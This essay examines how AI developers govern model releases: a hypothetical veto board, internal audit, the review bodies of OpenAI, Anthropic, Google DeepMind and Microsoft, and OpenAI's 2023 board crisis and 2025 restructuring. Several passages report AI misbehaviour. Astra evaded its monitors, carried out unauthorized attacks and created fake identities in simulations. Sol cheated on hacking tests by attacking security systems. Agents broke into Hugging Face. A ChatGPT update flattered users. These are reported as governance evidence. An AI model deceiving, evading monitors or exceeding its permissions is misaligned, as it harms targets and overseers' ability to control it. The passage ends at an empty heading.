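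### A board for a hypothetical developer

Imagine a developer that has seven directors, releases three major models a year, and wants an ethics board that can block dangerous ones. The board is part of a separate nonprofit. The company's charter forbids it to release a major model without the board's approval, and the nonprofit holds a special share that lets it block any change to that clause. The table lists the other main rules, how a determined management might evade each one, and a remedy. Some features come from Meta's board, but the numbers are illustrative.

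| Provision | Rule | How management could get round it | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Nine members, each working two days a week | Add seats and fill them with allies | The charter fixes the number at nine |
| Appointment | A committee of three picks the first members, who later choose their successors | Put loyal people on the committee | The independent directors, the research staff and an outside scientific academy each name one person |
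| Removal | Six of the other eight members must agree, and only for listed misconduct | Accuse a critic of leaking secrets | An outside arbitrator decides whether the misconduct took place |
| Terms | Three years, renewable once, with three seats up each year | Hint at a well-paid job afterwards | Members may not work for the company for two years after leaving |
| Quorum | Five members | Ask friendly members to stay away when critics want an inquiry | Any three members can open an inquiry without a meeting |
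| Vote | A release needs five votes in favor, however many attend | Announce a launch date first, so that refusal looks like sabotage | The company may not announce a date before the vote |
| Budget | $5 million a year, paid three years ahead | Threaten not to renew it | The company tops up the fund every year, and any cut takes effect three years later |
| Access | Raw test results and private interviews with staff | Bury the worst results in thousands of pages | The head of testing signs a list of the worst results, and internal auditors check it |
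| Trigger | Review before a new model reaches customers or most of the staff | Call the new model an update or a preview | A set rise in test scores triggers a review, whatever the company calls the model |

The $5 million budget would pay nine members $150,000 each and five technical and legal staff $350,000 each, leaving $1.9 million for outside testing and advice. That budget is a quarter of the $20 million a year that Meta's board receives. The trigger covers use by the company's own staff because a model can do harm before its release, for instance if somebody steals it.

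The ethics board is unelected and may be wrong, so somebody should also be able to correct it. Schuett and colleagues mention the option of letting the directors override it if they reach the same majority. If seven of the nine members (78%) voted against a release, six of the seven directors would have to vote to override them, since five would be only 71%. If the ethics board split five to four against, four directors would be enough. The veto would therefore be hard to override when a danger was obvious but easier when experts disagreed, which is probably when executives would push hardest for a release. To discourage overrides, the charter could bar executives from that vote and require the directors to publish the ethics board's objections 30 days before the release.

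The company could still move the work to a sister company, much as Google took over DeepMind's health team, so the clause would have to cover affiliates and anyone who buys the model. The remedies also make the board slower and more expensive, and each one gives a company another reason to refuse the whole design.

### Internal audit and the three lines of defense

The hypothetical board relies on internal auditors to check what managers tell it. An internal audit team examines whether a company's risk management works. It reports to the board of directors and is independent of the executives. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that part-time directors need such a team because they otherwise depend on information from the executives they supervise. The head of internal audit tells the directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's account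 of how large the risks are. The auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework, and staff could report concerns to them.

Internal audit is the last of the "three lines of defense", a way of dividing responsibility for risk that is especially popular in finance. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies it to AI companies. The researchers and product managers who build a model are the first line and must manage its risks. Specialists in risk, law and compliance are the second line, and they advise the builders and challenge their work. Internal auditors are the third line, and they check the work of the other two.

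Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. The research team runs the tests, and the risk specialists ask whether the testers tried hard enough to get dangerous answers. The auditors check whether the specialists saw the results in time to delay the release or only after executives had set the launch date, and then report what they found to the directors.

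Schuett thinks this arrangement would expose practices that look good on paper but fail in use, and risks that two teams each believe the other is handling. Critics reply that people in the first line often gain by taking risks, that the second line is often too close to them, and that many layers of checking give a false sense of security. Executives can also influence the auditors who are supposed to check them. Schuett answers that companies should set the system up carefully and use outside auditors as well. He admits that few people know both auditing and AI, and that an audit could delay a release by weeks or months.

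Gomez and colleagues write that auditors could examine a model, the systems around it (such as protection against theft), or the way the company makes decisions. Audits of a model reveal the most about its dangerous abilities but go out of date fastest, because users keep finding ways round the safeguards. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and stay valid for longer. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in staffing audits with both outside specialists and an internal head of audit, who can limit the most sensitive information to a few people.

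Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make somebody responsible for assuring the board of directors, or a similar body, that they manage the largest risks adequately. They can choose who does this work. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that such checks yet covered how AI companies govern themselves, rather than what particular models can do.

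### How much rests on evidence

Much of the case for these designs relies on analogy. Schuett and colleagues drew on a handful of existing boards and general arguments about incentives, but did not measure whether any design had reduced harm. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines of defense model reduces risk, and he describes his own argument as theoretical. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the model said their organization followed it, but companies may keep a popular system out of habit. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. Carcello and colleagues, whom Schuett cites, compared audited and unaudited units of the same companies and found that managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk, though their perceptions could have improved more than the risks did.

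*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) provides the most detailed look at working boards. It draws on interviews with 17 people who worked with AI or data science, eight of whom had a review board at their organization. Five of the eight boards, all in health or finance, could stop a project. The other three, one each in government, technology and health, could not. Many interviewees stressed that a board should fit into existing risk management, which hospitals and banks had but many technology companies lacked. The most common obstacle, which 13 of the 17 mentioned, was the tension between responsible AI and profit.

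Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective approaches, but this rests on the opinions of a few interviewees, some of whom they recruited at a conference on fairness and accountability. Nearly all the interviewees struggled to define success. Some boards counted reviews or approvals, and one treated a lack of public failures as success, although a company without a board could also avoid public failures by luck. Most of the boards were also internal bodies at organizations that do not build frontier models, so they provide little evidence about an external board with a veto at a company like OpenAI.

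Later research covers more companies but does not settle whether boards work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025. It found that steering committees and oversight boards were becoming more common, yet more than 120 of the studies reported that companies often gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Only two studies ran controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) looked at almost 3,000 companies across 11 sectors. According to Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it*, 40% of them reported that their board or one of its committees oversaw AI, but this figure does not measure the quality of that oversight.

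Two of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed wanted to count the mistakes their boards caught. A frontier developer could go further by recording its release plans and dates before each review, and later publishing how often the ethics board changed them. That record would help outsiders judge even a board that had never blocked a release.

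## Internal committees that review a model before release

At the companies that build the most capable models, the employees and executives who review a model before release do much of what a stronger ethics board would do. They see its test results before anyone outside the company, and they can ask for more tests, better safeguards or a delay. In the three lines of defense framework, they mostly belong to the second line, which challenges the people who build the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules for these reviews. The rules differ most in whether a reviewer can refuse a release or only advise against it.

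### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model is rated "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger and "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

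Before OpenAI releases a new model, its staff run automated tests, having decided in advance which scores would suggest that the model is dangerous. They test a version that rarely refuses requests, to find out how much help a determined attacker could get. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has reached a danger level or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an assessment by outside experts.

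If the model has reached a danger level, the group also gets a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could still cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk is left. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions, though it is supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The test results must reach the group before release, but the framework sets no minimum number of days, so the group might have as little as one evening to review them.

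The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes the final decision. That person can reject the group's advice or decide without it, so the group cannot hold up a decision. The company's leadership appoints the members for one year at a time and chooses the chair, who settles disagreements among them. If a member keeps objecting to launches, the chief executive can therefore decline to reappoint them instead of dismissing them.

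Members of the group have no formal right of appeal if OpenAI's chief executive overrules them. Their colleagues may learn of the disagreement, since OpenAI records the group's reasoning and employees can ask for a summary of the tests and the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, may also review the decision and demand reports. But the framework doesn't require the chief executive to tell the committee about a disagreement before the launch.

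The group also depends on the people who write its reports. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it, and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different dangers. That may work well if Jain puts their findings together, but otherwise the company could miss a danger that arises from a combination of abilities, such as a model that is good at both hacking and hiding what it does.

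### How Astra reached the public

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it was about to finish. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI had never given a model this rating. The 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified them. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

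According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks that summer, including some of Astra's, then continued on a smaller scale under stricter controls. On August 28, it restarted a large training run for future versions. In a September 1 announcement, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. Customers got the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

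OpenAI changed the product during those weeks. It delayed parts of the release and at first offered Astra's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. When tested with requests meant to trick it into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

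There are still reasons to doubt the decision. OpenAI decided what a Critical model needed while it had one waiting to go on sale, so commercial pressure may have influenced the standard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found later that month that Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For instance, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in the real world. But OpenAI had called it its "most aligned model to date", and an outside tester found a serious problem within weeks of the release.

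OpenAI's announcements of September 1 and 3 describe the tests and safeguards at length but don't mention what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, so outside readers can't tell from them whether the group wanted more time.

### A release that OpenAI called off

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in order to finish a task. The news broke the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

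This is very strong evidence that a safety review matters, because the company gave up a planned release even though doing so visibly hurt the company. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the decision as a stunt to make the technology sound powerful, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. In his article, Jackson does not identify the person or body that made the decision. If Sam Altman made it because the safety staff showed him bad results, the review worked by informing the chief executive. Such a review is useful, but it would not protect the public from a chief executive who saw the same results and wanted to go ahead.

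### Harm before release

A release review comes too late to prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still testing it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and every use of a model with access to tools.

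OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as Sol has access to tools. If an automated monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

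In one respect, this measure gives the staff on duty more power than the Safety Advisory Group. Work stops if the staff are unsure, but the chief executive can still release a model when the group is unsure. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI also added an alignment test that can block even internal use. Both measures make sense for models that are dangerous even before release, though managers could still weaken either one.

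### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker noted that the company's prospectus left this unclear.

At Anthropic, experts draft a Risk Report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for releasing or developing the models. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees reportedly also gave advice on the release of a model called Mythos.

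The officer's duties include approving decisions to release a model, so on paper the officer can refuse, which OpenAI's advisory group cannot do. But the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive and doesn't protect the officer from dismissal. Much therefore depends on who has the job. AI Productivity, a technology website, reported that Anthropic had given the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. A chief executive would find it much harder to remove a co-founder than an ordinary employee, though a co-founder may also have a large fortune tied to the company's success.

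Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than for every release, covering all the models it has on the market and some that it uses internally. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, it must publish a separate analysis. For a significantly riskier model that only its own staff use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of recognizing the risk, and staff may keep using the model in the meantime.

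The officer also now has a less definite standard to enforce. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a promise to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It argued that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The earlier example of two rival developers partly supports this argument, since one company's veto prevented much less damage when customers moved to the rival. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

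A fixed standard helps a reviewer say no to a superior, because the reviewer can point to the rule. Whether benefits justify risks is a matter of opinion, and the chief executive's opinion usually carries more weight. But a company can't write good standards for dangers it doesn't yet understand, which is presumably why OpenAI had left its standard for Critical models blank.

Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the danger. This is probably the strongest check in the policy, because a company in a race will find that argument the most tempting excuse, and the two people who run the process cannot make the decision alone. OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI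 must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival, but it does not need the directors' approval in advance.

The Trust can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report. The reviewers get the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism will normally arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it may later require the reviewers to finish their review before the board and the Trust look at the report.

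Anthropic's staff can also object. At least 200 employees see the full report, and anyone on staff can complain anonymously about a breach of the policy. The people who can receive a complaint about the officer must include at least one director. Anthropic has admitted some breaches, such as finishing some tests three days late in the policy's first year.

### Google DeepMind's councils and Microsoft's older system

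Google DeepMind's rules give a committee more formal power. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework requires a governance body to accept the written case for a model's safety before general release if the model has reached one of the company's danger thresholds. Two internal councils can serve as that body. The Responsibility and Safety Council, which the chief operating officer and the vice president for responsibility co-chaired in 2025, checks research and products against Google's AI Principles. The AGI Safety Council, which DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg led in 2025, works on extreme risks from very capable systems.

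Legg is a serious appointment, and requiring a council's approval is stronger than allowing it to advise. But the framework doesn't specify which body decides in a given case, and senior managers sit on the councils. The rule also applies only after the company concludes that a model has reached a threshold.

Microsoft's Aether committee, an earlier form of internal review, brought together researchers, engineers and lawyers to advise senior executives on difficult uses of AI. Eric Horvitz, who helped lead it, said in 2018 that Microsoft had turned down significant sales on the committee's advice and had limited what some other customers could do with its technology. In 2019 the company added an Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules product teams must follow and reviews sensitive cases. Aether mostly dealt with particular customers and uses. That approach suits a company that can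 refuse a contract, but it is less useful for a general-purpose model that millions of people will use in ways nobody has reviewed.

In March 2023 Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team, which had helped designers apply the company's principles to products. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had shrunk from about 30 members in 2020 to seven after a reorganization in 2022. During the reorganization, an executive told the team that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI's latest models in customers' hands very quickly. The Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the company's rules, survived, but Microsoft lost some of the people who could notice a product team ignoring those rules.

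Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve any model above a certain level of ability, such as GPT-4, before either company could release it. The board gave people outside a developer's own management the power to block a release, which internal committees do not. But Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and was building OpenAI's models into Bing and other products, so the board members from both companies worked for businesses that profited from a release.

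### What insiders know, and what it costs them to object

An internal reviewer can study versions of a model that customers never get, read the model's reasoning and question the people who trained it. Outsiders usually have less time and less access. The difference matters most when a danger appears only in unreleased models, as it did at Hugging Face.

A company may not act on the warnings it receives. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI, some of its expert testers had warned that the model seemed slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and a sample of users liked it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it and admitted that it should have listened to the testers. The harm was far below the level that the Safety Advisory Group exists to prevent, but the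 case suggests that a company can easily set aside reviewers' concerns when the measured results are good.

Reviewers' financial interests may also discourage them from objecting. A reviewer who holds $20 million of the company's shares would lose $1 million if an objection delayed a model and the delay lowered the share price by 5%. If releasing the model carried a 1% chance of an accident that would halve the share price, the expected loss from staying silent would be only $100,000. In this example, the shares give the reviewer ten times as much financial reason to avoid a delay as to prevent an accident.

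Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy requires internal reviewers to give up their shares. The outsiders who review Anthropic's Risk Reports, however, may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company, and neither they nor their organization may have a financial interest in it. Applying the same rule to the Responsible Scaling Officer would be difficult because shares are a large part of senior staff's pay at such companies. But Anthropic could pay the officer in cash and let only the board dismiss them, which would remove some of the pressure while keeping an insider's knowledge.

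Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, but that no private company should make such decisions, because a rival may take advantage of the delay. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. A government would need much of the information the internal reviewers have, and would probably have to get it from them. But the AI Security Institute's results on Astra suggest that outsiders with enough access can find problems that a company's own review did not prevent.

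## OpenAI's nonprofit board, from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI is the best-known AI company controlled by a charity. In November 2023 the charity's board used its right to dismiss the chief executive, then agreed four days later to take him back. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to reorganize only after it accepted a list of conditions. The most important conditions concern a small committee of the charity's board that can stop a model's release.

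### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no owners. Its directors chose their own successors and owed their duty to its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for enough computing power, so they created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and could dismiss its chief executive. Bizz Buzz explains that investors in a business owned by a nonprofit can take a share of the profits, but typically get no seat on the board and no say in who does, because that would look like a conflict of interest.

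OpenAI also capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million stake produced $5 billion in profits, for example, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable businesses in history, which its founders thought AGI might make possible.

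Other rules protected the board from financial pressure. Most directors could not hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. The board would also decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI.

No investor could outvote the board, but the company the board controlled could not run without Microsoft or its own staff. Microsoft supplied the money and the servers and had a license to most of what OpenAI had already built. The staff held stakes in the company's profits and could find work elsewhere within days.

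By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three other directors had left earlier that year and the board had not replaced them, so four votes were enough to dismiss Altman.

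### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They told Altman on a video call and published the decision soon afterwards. In a statement quoted by Stokel-Walker, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed him.

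On Saturday investors began pressing for Altman's return. They and the staff had a lot to lose, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares, which went through the following February. The chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal came from a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with wrongdoing or the company's safety practices. This did not calm people, because it left them wondering why the board had acted.

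Altman came back to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. Murati had sided with him, so that night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. The other three still supported it.

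Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides reached a deal. Altman would return as chief executive, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley would leave the board. D'Angelo would stay, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary. The departing directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. Microsoft soon got a seat as a non-voting observer.

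Nobody asked a court to overturn Altman's dismissal. The staff, the investors and Microsoft had no vote on it, but they changed what would happen if the directors upheld it. The directors could have been left with legal control of a company with almost no employees, while its former staff built the same technology at Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission. Even a director who cared only about safety could reasonably have decided that this would be worse than reinstating Altman.

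According to the employees' letter, the directors had told managers that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible reading of a charity's duty, since OpenAI existed to make AGI go well, not to stay in business. But it was a weak bargaining position once Microsoft had offered every employee a job, because destroying the company would not have stopped the work.

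### Three accounts of the dismissal

The board said it fired Altman for a lack of candor. Sutskever gave more detail in 2025, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of turning executives against one another.

Toner and McCauley published their account in May 2024. According to Coinlive, they wrote that Altman's conduct over a long period had kept the board from properly supervising important decisions and the company's safety procedures. Toner said in a podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. She and McCauley concluded that self-governance at AI companies could not reliably withstand the pressure to make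 money, and that governments should regulate the companies.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but no full report. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their authority, but in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct had not required his dismissal. Altman then rejoined the board. When Toner and McCauley's article appeared, directors who now served with him rejected it and cited the investigation.

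| Account | Reason for the dismissal | Lesson if the account is right |
|---|---|---|
| The board, November 2023 | Altman was not candid with the directors | A board needs its own sources of information, and must be ready to show its evidence when it acts |
| Toner and McCauley, 2024 | His conduct stopped the board from overseeing decisions and safety procedures | A company's own board cannot restrain it once enough money is at stake, so governments must |
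| WilmerHale's investigators, 2024 | Trust broke down, and no safety concern prompted the decision | The episode was a badly handled dismissal, and it says little about whether a board could stop a dangerous model |

There is good evidence that no particular model was the cause of Altman's removal. Shear, whom the rebelling directors had just appointed, said that weekend that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. This conflicts with Toner and McCauley's account less than it seems to, because if a chief executive gives directors false information about how the company tests its products, they lose both their trust in him and their ability to judge whether those products are safe. The two former directors described the loss of that ability, whereas the investigators were explaining the vote.

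The directors who commissioned the investigation had joined the board as part of the deal that restored Altman, and a finding that he had to leave would have reopened the crisis. The findings could still be right, but these circumstances are a reason to want the full report.

The investigators' criticism of the directors' haste is harder to turn into advice. Warning Microsoft and the staff might have won some of them over, but Toner has said the directors kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. She was probably right, given what he achieved in four days. The directors could still have prepared a fuller explanation and chosen a successor willing to keep the job on their terms.

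Whichever account is right, people without a vote reversed the decision. That doesn't mean they would reverse every decision. The staff rebelled because they had lost a popular leader and nobody would tell them why. They might react quite differently to a three-month delay of a model with a documented flaw, and some would probably support it.

### The structure agreed in October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Former employees, charity lawyers and campaigners objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, reviewed the plan for about a year. OpenAI decided in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control and completed a revised restructuring that October.

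The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company. That share may since have shrunk. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by legal advocates who opposed the restructuring, notes that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the older shares make up 730/852 of the company, and the Foundation's 26% has become about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion. Investors' profits no longer have a cap, so the Foundation has given up its claim to everything above a very high limit in exchange for about a quarter of the company's value. It can spend that money sooner, but it will get much less if profits reach the extreme levels the cap was meant for.

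The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, regardless of how much of the company it owns. These shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, although the California Attorney General's memorandum does not describe that power as exclusive. The table lists the memorandum's main conditions and the most obvious limit of each. Delaware obtained very similar conditions.

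| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation appoints and can remove every company director | The Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares |
| Major changes | The Foundation must approve in writing a change to the company's stated purpose, a sale of its main assets and most new kinds of stock that can vote for directors | Most of the people who approve also sit on the company's board |
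| Safety decisions | Company directors consider only the mission | The memorandum does not define a safety or security issue |
| Releases | The Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The committee has to learn of the problem first |
| Resources | The company gives the Foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge | The contract is private |
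| Overlap | Within a year, two Foundation directors will not serve on the company's board | All the others may serve on both |
| Reporting | The company publishes a report on its mission every year, and its senior staff meet California's lawyers quarterly | OpenAI decides most of what goes into the report |
| Notice | California hears 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a serious cut in its rights | Notice lets the state go to court but is not a veto |

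The condition on safety decisions is much stricter than the balancing Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation. When OpenAI's directors consider delaying a risky release, they are not allowed to count lost sales as a loss to shareholders. Not For Private Gain calls this the most important concession the states won.

Directors can also easily satisfy the rule in form while ignoring its purpose. A director who wants to release a risky model can argue that the revenue will pay for safety research, or that a less careful company will otherwise take the lead. Both arguments concern the mission and either might be sincere, so it would be hard to prove in court that the director was really thinking of the share price. The advocates want OpenAI to publish the contract that defines which decisions the rule covers, since a narrow definition would exclude most product decisions.

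OpenAI has also changed the wording of its mission. Fortune reported that the nonprofit's tax filing for 2024, released in November 2025, dropped the word "safely", which had appeared in all its earlier filings. Alnoor Ebrahim, the scholar who noticed the change, found it ominous. The change probably has little legal effect, because the states' conditions refer to the mission in the nonprofit's founding certificate, not the summary on a tax form. The company must also keep publishing the OpenAI Charter, which in September 2026 still contained the promise to step aside for a careful rival. OpenAI's newer principles leave out that promise.

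Only the state can enforce the memorandum against OpenAI. A member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken it can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under it. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the memorandum alone.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original proposal. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill similarly told Stokel-Walker that earlier plans would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little real control over the business. Investors did not seem to mind the conditions. The Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months later, according to The Fletcher School.

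OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. Most changes that would weaken the Foundation's Class N shares require the Foundation's consent, so new shareholders could not simply vote away its control, but they could pressure the people who give that consent.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee that can halt a release began with much less power and independence. OpenAI (2024) announced it on May 28, 2024, as the company began to train a new frontier model. The committee was to review the company's safeguards for 90 days and make recommendations to the full board. Its members were four directors, including Altman, and five senior staff, including the heads of security and of safety systems, so six of the nine worked for the company they were reviewing.

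The timing suggests that OpenAI also wanted to answer its critics. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led its research on controlling very capable AI together, had left earlier that month. Leike accused the company of neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products". Fortune (2024) observed that Altman's place on the committee might attract scrutiny after such criticism.

Two people from outside OpenAI soon joined the committee. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, arrived in June, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how to make AI models robust, followed in August. In September, OpenAI accepted the committee's recommendation to become an oversight committee of the board, chaired by Kolter. Altman and the staff members left, and the remaining members were Kolter, Nakasone, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.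 The Decoder reported that senior managers would brief them on the safety tests for each major model, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release until they were satisfied.

The states' 2025 conditions mostly formalized powers the committee already had, and Kolter thought so too, according to SecurityWeek. Formalizing those powers still mattered because OpenAI's board, which could have changed them in 2024 without telling anyone, must now notify the attorney general before any material change. The committee also belongs to the Foundation, so the company's board cannot abolish it.

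Under the memorandum, the committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This lets the committee act on dangers that OpenAI didn't think to measure. For example, a model could stay below all three thresholds in the company's Preparedness Framework and still deceive its users or lead teenagers to depend on it. The committee could stop the launch even if the internal Safety Advisory Group saw no breach of the framework and the chief executive approved it.

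The memorandum also provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A tied vote would block a model's release if the committee had to approve it, but not if the committee could only object. The word "effective" could describe either arrangement, and OpenAI has not published the contract.

The chair's access to safety information also has a gap. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever safety information that board receives. If managers keep a worrying result from the company's directors, Kolter would not receive it automatically and would have to know enough to ask for it.

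### Musk's lawsuit and what it revealed

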